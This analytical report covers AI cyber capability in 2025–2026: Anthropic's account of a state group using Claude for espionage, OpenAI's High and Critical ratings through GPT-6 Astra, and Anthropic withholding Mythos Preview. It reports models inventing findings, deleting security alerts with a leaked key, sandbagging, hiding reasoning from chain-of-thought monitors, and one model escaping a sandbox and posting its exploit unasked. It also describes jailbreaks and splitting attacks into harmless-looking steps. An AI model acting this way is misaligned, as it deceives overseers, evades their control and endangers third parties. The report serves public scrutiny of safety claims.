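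A rough calculation from the two timed examples puts the human operator's share of the time mostly below the 10–20% that Anthropic estimated for the whole campaign. If the shortest review accompanied Claude's shortest run, and the longest review its longest run, the operator's share was 3–4% in the first example and 4–5% in the second. The highest share any pairing gives is about 14%, for ten minutes of review and a one-hour run. Anthropic may have picked examples from the most automated phases, or its estimate may include work that the examples leave out. Hours are also a doubtful measure, since Claude can spend an hour on something an expert would have skipped.

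The figure also appears to exclude the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that humans had done this work and that it was the hardest part of the system. It involved writing the software that coordinated the instances of Claude, setting up servers and connecting the tools. The group could reuse the framework for every target, so the effort of building it, per attack, would fall as the number of targets grew. But skilled people built the system before Claude did any of this work, which matters when judging whether Claude could enable a beginner to carry out espionage.

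Klein estimated that the same operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. If one operator did the work of ten, the human share of the effort would be about a tenth, which matches the low end of Anthropic's estimate. But Anthropic did not publish the number of operators, and both estimates came from the same investigators. Klein said Anthropic had not called the operation fully automatic because "you still need a human operator". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses the more cautious phrase "partially autonomous", which describes the case better than Anthropic's "without substantial human intervention", given how much depended on human preparation and approval.

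### Errors by Claude and by Anthropic

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic regarded as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

These errors reduced the value of the automation, because an operator who has to test every password saves much less time than one would expect from the percentages. Anthropic published no error rate, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much useful work remained after the checking. Some of the approval points were probably there because the group wanted control over an espionage operation, but others were there because Claude's reports were unreliable. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that human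 review was necessary because Claude exaggerated its own access.

Anthropic also conceded that the attackers had relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source security testing tools, with little custom malware or advanced exploit development. The group mainly contributed the software that connected these tools to Claude. Anthropic considered this more concerning, because other groups could assemble the same parts. That is plausible, but the case does not establish that less experienced groups could now mount such attacks, since Anthropic described this group as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

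Anthropic originally wrote in its announcement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate at least hundreds of times lower. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, so it supports the claim that the attack was automated. However, Lee repeated the original figure after the December hearing and used it to argue that attacks now moved too fast for defences that depend on human coordination.

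### The dispute over the evidence

Many security specialists were unimpressed, mainly because the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that government agencies had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese espionage, whereas Anthropic's readers could not tell whether they had been victims too. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on.

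The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected similar complaints. A security specialist who writes as djnn objected that Anthropic had not named the tools, described the stolen information or explained how a defender could recognise an AI agent in a network. The Stack contrasted the report with one that the security company Volexity published in October about another group, apparently linked to China. Volexity also concluded that the attackers were using language models, but its report included indicators of compromise.

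Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. Graham also testified that Anthropic had shared indicators with partners. This answers part of the complaint, since those partners could look for the attackers, but it does not help other organisations or let independent researchers check Anthropic's account. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer.

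Published indicators would not have shown whether Claude did most of the work, which was the main question. They could only have confirmed that someone attacked certain organisations from certain machines. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from odd decisions and the pace and variety of the attacks. Anthropic had much better evidence, the exchanges between the attackers and Claude, but kept it private. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Without them, she said, nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done.

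Several institutions have since treated the case as established, but they add little independent confirmation. The House committee drew on Anthropic's report in its letters inviting witnesses. Based on the testimony, Lee called the campaign the first confirmed instance of AI agents conducting most of an attack. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods used by security teams worldwide, has an entry titled *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. The entry cites published reporting, lists more than twenty techniques, and describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". Graham's testimony carries somewhat more weight than a company blog post because he was under oath, but he was still presenting Anthropic's own findings.

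Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Anthropic was using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest of his own, because Meta had released open models. The Stack also noted that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of information security, had claimed that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model in Clinton's example seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix.

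Anthropic stood to gain from a dramatic account of Claude's hacking ability, which would advertise the model's power. The report recommends that security teams adopt AI, which Anthropic sells, and Graham used his testimony to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy the company already supported. But Anthropic also admitted that a foreign government's hackers had used its product for up to two weeks before it noticed, and that its safeguards had failed to stop them. It volunteered Claude's fabrications and the failed intrusions, which make the model look less capable. These admissions make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaign, but it could still have exaggerated by choosing the most impressive way to measure it.

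Both sides accept that the success rate was low. Four successes in 30 would be about 13%. Murray suggested that Claude's false reports might explain why so few attempts succeeded. They may, but the rate alone is weak evidence of how much Claude helped, because nobody has published the rate that human hackers would have achieved against the same targets. A spy agency may also consider an operation worthwhile if it gets into one important ministry. If one operator could attempt what had previously taken ten people, the group could tolerate many more failures. Graham told Congress that the case was not important because of what the attack had accomplished.

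Beaumont also objected that the techniques were "off-the-shelf" and that existing defences could detect them. The Stack noted that software for connecting AI models to hacking tools was already easy to obtain, and CyberScoop recalled that researchers at New York University had earlier that year used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Anthropic did not really dispute that the techniques were ordinary, but it claimed that the attackers had combined them into a largely automatic operation and used it successfully on real targets.

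This objection is also in tension with the suspicion that the story is exaggerated. If the parts were easy to obtain and academics had already built something similar, it is plausible that a well-resourced state group did so too. Murray himself thought it unsurprising that a programming agent could do many of the tasks in an intrusion, but was more doubtful that the attackers had got it to do them reliably.

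Anthropic returned to the case in June 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which compared GTG-1002 with other attackers in a study of 832 accounts that the company had banned. It classified their behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, in which a tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as lateral movement, and a technique is a way of achieving it. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics, while the median attacker had used 16 techniques. But dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk had profiles comparable to GTG-1002's, and several rated as low risk had used more than 30 techniques.

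The profile thus supports Beaumont on one point, since the range of techniques was not exceptional. But Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 because it had used Claude to execute the attack and link its stages, and Claude had decided along the way what to do and which data to collect. They also wrote that the group had compromised critical infrastructure as well as government targets, in several countries. In November, Anthropic had named only major technology corporations and government agencies as examples of confirmed victims.

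Anthropic devised the scale on which 100 is the maximum score, and calculates the score by adding up its own assessments of the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The score of 100 therefore partly restates Anthropic's earlier judgement that Claude had contributed a great deal, and is not independent evidence of how much Claude did. The comparison with other banned accounts is more useful, because it shows that Anthropic had studied many attackers with similar techniques and still considered this one unusual. Guru and colleagues did not publish the exchanges that would let others check that judgement.

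The November report also does not name the version of Claude that the attackers used. It mentions only Claude and Claude Code, and Claude Code can run on different models. Anthropic had released Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 in the four months before it detected the campaign, and the attackers might have used one or more of them. Without the version, nobody outside Anthropic can match the operation to a particular system card, so it is harder to judge whether the campaign contradicted what Anthropic had said about its models.

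## Why did OpenAI warn of High cyber capability, and how did it reach Critical?

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) on 18 November 2025, five days after Anthropic reported the espionage campaign. OpenAI called the new model, built for its programming agent Codex, "very capable in the cybersecurity domain" but placed it below High. It expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future", and less than ten months later it rated one of them Critical.

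### Why a score of 76% did not settle the rating

OpenAI had studied earlier cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required attackers to discover advanced exploits, carry an attack through from start to finish, and work consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. It tested these skills separately, using professional-level CTF challenges for exploits and its cyber range for complete attacks. For consistency, it used CVE-Bench, a public set of real vulnerabilities in web applications.

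OpenAI reported in its December post that the CTF score rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company attributed much of the model's progress to compaction, a process that lets a model continue a task after it has filled its context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once). Hacking tools produce long outputs, and a model without compaction may fill its window before it finds the right approach.

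As with o3, a challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, so 76% is the share of challenges solved, not the share of attempts that succeeded. OpenAI had revised the challenges in July and removed trivial ones, which probably explains why GPT-5 appeared to do so much worse than o3.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges have solutions prepared by their designers. OpenAI acknowledged that they do not test whether a model can plan a whole campaign, deceive people or adapt when defenders respond. The 76% score was below OpenAI's threshold for potentially High capability, but the company did not publish that threshold.

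The results on the other tests were also mixed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of the eight range scenarios for which OpenAI reported a result, including the online retailer scenario, which o3 had failed even with a rough plan. But the range had few of a real company's defences. On CVE-Bench, the model had to find and exploit flaws without seeing the source code or a description of them. It did better than earlier models, but OpenAI judged that it still made mistakes too often for large-scale attacks.

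Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5, found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The new model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium and 1 hard. On OpenAI's CTF test, the score had nearly tripled between the two models. One likely reason the results differ is that Irregular did not make full use of compaction, the feature OpenAI credited with much of the gain. If that is the reason, Irregular's tests understated what the model could do. OpenAI nevertheless cited Irregular's finding that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

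OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating. It also asked the company to make its tests harder, ensure that outside testers drew out its models' full ability, and consider whether the framework's definition of High missed any routes to severe harm.

### The December warning

On 10 December, OpenAI announced that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach" High. This planning assumption did not apply to any model already released. OpenAI expected capabilities to keep rising and began preparing protections, including a programme that would give vetted defenders access to stronger capabilities.

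The post described High differently from the framework. According to the post, a model is High if it can write working zero-day exploits that break into well-defended systems remotely, or meaningfully help attackers with complex, covert intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The framework's two examples were automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets and automated exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities.

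The post's standard for exploits is higher than the framework's. An n-day in common business software can be operationally relevant, but the post mentions only zero-days in well-defended systems, which is close to the framework's definition of Critical. A reader who knew only the post might rate a model that automates n-day attacks below High, although the framework could rate it High. The post's standard for intrusions is lower in one respect, because a model could qualify by helping skilled people without automating their work. OpenAI returned to the framework's wording in February, so the post seems to have been a loose public summary and not a new rule.

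Jon Abbott, co-founder of ThreatAware, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* that the warning showed the need to focus on basic protections. These protections help against a growing number of ordinary attacks, but they help less against the zero-days OpenAI described.

The next Codex model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities", but OpenAI concluded that it did not reach High either.

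### A precautionary High

OpenAI first treated a launch as High for cyber capability on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency.

The two models did equally well on the CTF challenges. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three of 102 attempts. If OpenAI judged consistency mainly by this score, there was very little difference between the model it treated as High and the one below High.

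The range results show a clearer improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 9 for the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of that program, work out how it functioned and exploit the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the required memory addresses. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many security alerts, found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed the scenario.

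The model needed only one success in 16 trials to pass on the range, and OpenAI again noted that the range did not represent a hardened target. The model also failed the hardest scenario that involved evading defences. Irregular's tests showed little sign of a breakthrough. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 53% on evasion. GPT-5.2-Thinking, an earlier general-purpose model, averaged 100%, 80% and 53%, though Irregular ran it in a different agent framework. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. So OpenAI had not shown that the model could automate an attack on a reasonably hardened organisation, which is the capability the definition of High requires.

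In both November and February, OpenAI said that a model had to do excellently on all three tests to be High, but that doing so did not prove it was High. Until February, OpenAI could therefore cite a failed test as evidence of inability, and anyone who disagreed had to show that the test had missed something. Once a model passed all three, OpenAI needed other evidence of inability to avoid the High safeguards. It could have cited CyScenarioBench, as it had cited Irregular's hard challenges in November, but it treated the model as High instead.

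This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. A mistaken High rating inconveniences legitimate users, while a mistaken denial could leave a dangerous model without adequate protection. But the public learns little from "cannot rule out" about how likely the capability is. A model with a 10% chance of being High could get the same treatment as one with a 90% chance.

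Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dropped the uncertainty. Fortune (2026) quoted his description of GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

OpenAI was also less cautious about its own use of the model. The framework could be read as requiring safeguards inside the company for any model with High cyber capability. In the system card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it meant only models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It admitted that it had no robust test of such autonomy, but did not treat that doubt as a reason for safeguards, as it had with doubt about cyber capability.

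Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on knowledge questions, for example in biology. The model had also become better at sabotaging AI research when told to, and Apollo noted that this might weaken arguments that a model is safe mainly because it lacks a capability. Deliberate underperformance could affect any test that a developer uses to rule out a capability, although Apollo's tests did not measure how much the model could help cybercriminals.

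### Six months at High

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had assessed its previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High rather than Critical. These presumably include GPT-5.5, which the company did not name.

The models improved considerably while their rating stayed at High. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of 10 challenges, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). By September, OpenAI had retired its CTF set and CVE-Bench because scores had reached their ceiling. Rating a model High still involved a narrower claim of inability, that the model was not Critical, but the tests OpenAI had used to rate earlier models below High could no longer support that claim.

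### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It described "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" but published no scores, so outsiders could not yet judge the evidence.

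OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the safeguards were ready.

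Some of the pauses that summer had another cause. OpenAI had suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later explained that this followed an incident in which the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons to slow down. At the time, the company was still holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

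OpenAI continued Astra training and tests that met the new controls. The framework arguably allows this, because it requires a halt at Critical only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided which controls were adequate.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. In February it had said only that it could not rule out High, but it now asserted that the model had the capability. It repeated both conditions in the definition, zero-day exploits and novel end-to-end attacks, but did not say which one Astra had met. Its description of Astra closely follows the zero-day condition.

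Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

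Two trials on widely used software provided better evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subagents (other instances of a model, each working on part of the task). In the first trial, it took 29 hours to find several unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and combine them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and after another 12 hours it succeeded against the official release. In the second trial, Astra took at most 12 hours to find flaws in a hardened operating system and use them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

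Irregular's results were more mixed. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra exploited zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI had enough evidence to treat Astra as Critical, but its public evidence is too narrow to show that Astra met the definition, which requires zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described successes against two hardened targets, while Irregular found none that met its own stricter description. The two may define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI may have given Astra more time and computing power. Test results are also only a lower bound on what a model can do.

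The evidence that Astra met the other condition, carrying out novel attacks from start to finish, is weaker. Astra solved 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. But it averaged only 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex in February, although the two models may have been tested on different challenges. OpenAI reported no trial in which Astra broke into a defended company network and stayed hidden there.

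OpenAI began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The framework has no cyber threshold above Critical, so OpenAI could no longer claim that Astra was below any threshold. On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treated both as High rather than Critical.

### Protections in place of inability

Once OpenAI treated a model as High, it relied on safeguards to release the model safely. In February, the first safeguard was training the model to refuse harmful requests, such as stealing passwords or writing malware for use against someone else's systems. A classifier then looked for conversations about cybersecurity and passed them to a second model, which judged how dangerous they were. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guidance page for Codex users, explains that the company sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model with less cyber capability.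 OpenAI could also restrict or ban the accounts behind those requests.

Because defenders need many of the same techniques as attackers, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave verified users more freedom to search for vulnerabilities, analyse malware or test an organisation's defences with its permission. Ordinary logged-in users also had the model's High capabilities by default, and had to verify their identity only if they often used the riskier functions.

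In OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor missed about 22% of dangerous prompts and 11% of dangerous responses. About three-quarters of the responses it flagged were false alarms. Hired testers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours of work, or about one every 229 hours. Each got past the monitor on all six sample requests. The British AI Security Institute developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk acceptable, because a successful attacker would face further monitoring and could lose their account.

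It also listed an "under-studied" weakness: an attacker can split a campaign into steps that each look harmless. The operators of the campaign that Anthropic reported in November had done this with Claude.

For Astra, OpenAI strengthened these protections and restricted the most dangerous functions from the start. Only a small group of testers could initially use the model for advanced cyber work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access through a trusted-access tier called Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI limited the released model to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocked it from creating exploits.

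In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration exploit under ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on an organisation's defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on whether OpenAI can keep criminals out of the programme and protect its members' accounts. OpenAI recognised stolen accounts as a threat and required individual members to turn on extra account security.

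Astra also resisted manipulation better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the outside monitors, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI itself found new ways to get help with exploits, and added defences against them.

OpenAI also had to guard against cyberattacks that Astra might start without a user's request. It added monitors that read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) and can stop a task. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. That weakens the monitoring and would also weaken any future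 claim that a similar model is safe because it failed a test.

### Are the warnings also marketing?

A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its skill with code. Critics had already accused Anthropic of marketing when it published its espionage report, and OpenAI had similar incentives. In its December warning, OpenAI promoted Aardvark, its product for finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI also sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides when to publish the results. It has not published the pass marks it used in February or named the browser and operating system that Astra broke into.

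The counterargument is that a higher rating also has drawbacks for OpenAI. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, and it estimated in August that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security. OpenAI also made the model look less impressive by publishing Irregular's failures to break into fully hardened targets and its own suspicion that Astra had seen test answers.

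These costs make it unlikely that the Critical rating was only a publicity exercise. OpenAI may still have exaggerated, since it had reasons to be seen acting cautiously after the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders will be able to check part of the evidence if the makers of the affected software publish the flaws Astra found. They have no similar way to check the February rating, because it depended on unpublished pass marks.

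## How did Anthropic and Google change their conclusions in 2026?

In November 2025 Anthropic denied that its newest model had catastrophic cyber capabilities. Less than five months later, it withheld another model from general release, largely because that model could find and exploit zero-days. Unlike OpenAI, which had measured its models against thresholds defined in advance, Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so the evidence for its change of position comes from the wording of its system cards and its decisions about who could use each model.

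### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 appeared less than two weeks after the report on the espionage campaign. In it, the company wrote that the model "does not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain", almost the same conclusion it had reached about Opus 4 in May. Anthropic also announced the first unassisted success by a Claude model on a network challenge, but it had already credited Opus 4 with that first, so it may have reused part of the earlier text.

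Anthropic acknowledged the espionage campaign and the extortion case from the summer. It wrote that the threat might change as models became more autonomous, and that it might then have to reconsider its tests and protections. These statements are consistent with its denial because, under Anthropic's policy, an incident is catastrophic only if it could kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the espionage campaign, which broke into a handful of organisations, falls far short of that.

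Anthropic had dropped its denial by February 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that the model had "meaningfully improved cyber capabilities that may be useful to both attackers and defenders". Opus 4.6 solved 45 of 49 CTF challenges in five categories, including all five that involved networks of several machines. Anthropic treated network challenges as a key indicator of catastrophic risk, although it described these five as easy or medium. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model for a week and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source and commercial software.

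Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its current cyber tests, meaning that the scores were too high to measure further progress. On Cybench, the public CTF collection, the model solved every challenge at least once in 30 attempts and 93% of them on an average attempt. CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source projects from a short description, could still measure improvement, since Opus 4.6 scored 66%. But Anthropic had also seen "signs of capabilities we expected to appear further in the future" in its own informal testing, although the model still failed many of the hardest tasks.

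The same month, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it had passed all three of the company's tests. Anthropic's policy did not link any cyber test result to protections, but the company added some anyway, including faster detection of misuse and the option of blocking malicious traffic as it happened. Anthropic admitted that this might obstruct some legitimate security research.

### What Anthropic said Mythos Preview could do

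Anthropic began using an early version of its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, internally on 24 February. Because it was worried about the model's general abilities, it first held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, stated that the model could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them with minimal human guidance.

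Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the company's model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and browser. It described three examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

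The makers of the software had already fixed these flaws, so outsiders could examine them. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A match can prove that Anthropic had written up a particular flaw by April, but not that the flaw was serious or that the total ran to thousands.

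Anthropic's most informative controlled test used the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had earlier found ways to crash Firefox 147, but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this into a formal test with 50 groups of crashes and five attempts at each. The model had to choose a promising crash and develop it into an attack that could copy a secret file. Mythos Preview succeeded far more reliably than Opus 4.6. Almost every success used the same two flaws, so Anthropic repeated the test without them, and Mythos Preview still did better. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

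The test environment contained Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox (the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer) or other extra defences, so a success was only part of a real browser attack. Still, both models faced the same conditions, so the gap between them is good evidence of a large improvement in writing exploits. The other scores add less evidence. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges in all ten attempts, but Opus 4.6 had already come close. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym.

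An incident in internal testing worried Anthropic for a different reason. A simulated user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a locked-down computer and message the researcher in charge. The model found a multi-step way onto the open internet and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. However, outside testers found that the model could not discover any new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox. The two results are consistent if the first computer was less well secured.

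### Why Anthropic withheld it

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. It reasoned that general access would help attackers as well as defenders. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned. Its terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity.

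The purpose was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and that some of those models might reach people with no commitment to using them safely. If the partners fixed enough flaws first, attackers would have fewer to exploit. But after a flaw is found, someone still has to confirm it, write a fix and distribute it. Each published fix also creates an n-day, so a large number of discoveries could temporarily give attackers more flaws to exploit in systems that nobody has updated.

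Anthropic monitored the partners with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works. The probes looked for three kinds of use. "Prohibited use" covered tasks like building computer worms, which almost never have a benign purpose. "High risk dual use" covered tasks like exploit development, which defenders sometimes need but which can do great harm. "Dual use" covered common tasks like searching for vulnerabilities. During Glasswing the probes raised alerts but did not block anything, because blocking would have hindered defenders. Safety therefore depended mainly on the choice of partners and on how well those partners could protect their accounts.

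Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026, set out sceptics' case that Anthropic had exaggerated. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a serious objection to the idea that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, though equal scores mean little on tests that both models nearly complete. It is a weaker objection to withholding the model. If a competitor reached the same level within about two months, Anthropic was right that the ability would spread quickly, and the head start was short.

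Anthropic also stood to gain from the announcement, which advertised the model to some of the world's largest software buyers. After their credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But Anthropic also gave up the revenue from a general release of its best model, at least for a time, even though no rule required it to.

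### A decision outside the policy

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the third version of the policy, from February 2026. Anthropic's conclusions under that version covered known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of AI research. They did not cover cyber, which the card discussed in a separate section. The third version therefore appears to have no formal cyber threshold, like the version before it.

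Anthropic concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low" for the model, even though it considered the model too dangerous to sell to the public.

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic had explained why it had no cyber threshold. No past cyberattack had caused a catastrophe as its policy defined the word, so Anthropic was highly uncertain whether a single attack could. OpenAI defined severe harm in much the same terms and faced the same uncertainty, but set two cyber thresholds anyway. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident also excludes damage that builds up over many attacks. In its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic estimated that cybercrime might already cost the world about $500 billion a year. A model that doubled that figure through thousands of moderate attacks would do damage on the scale of a catastrophe without any single attack meeting the definition.

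Without a threshold, Anthropic can respond to dangers it didn't foresee when it wrote the policy, as it did in April. But it could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking the policy, and outsiders have no written standard for checking its next decision. Anthropic has also made commitments in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it assesses systemic risks under Californian and European law.

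### One model in two forms

In April, Anthropic said it eventually wanted ordinary users to have models as capable as Mythos Preview, but it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. In late May it released Claude Opus 4.8, which it judged no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. On 9 June it released two forms of a model more capable than either.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the two models share the same weights but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to everyone and blocked high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5 and released it only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks",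 though this was not a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

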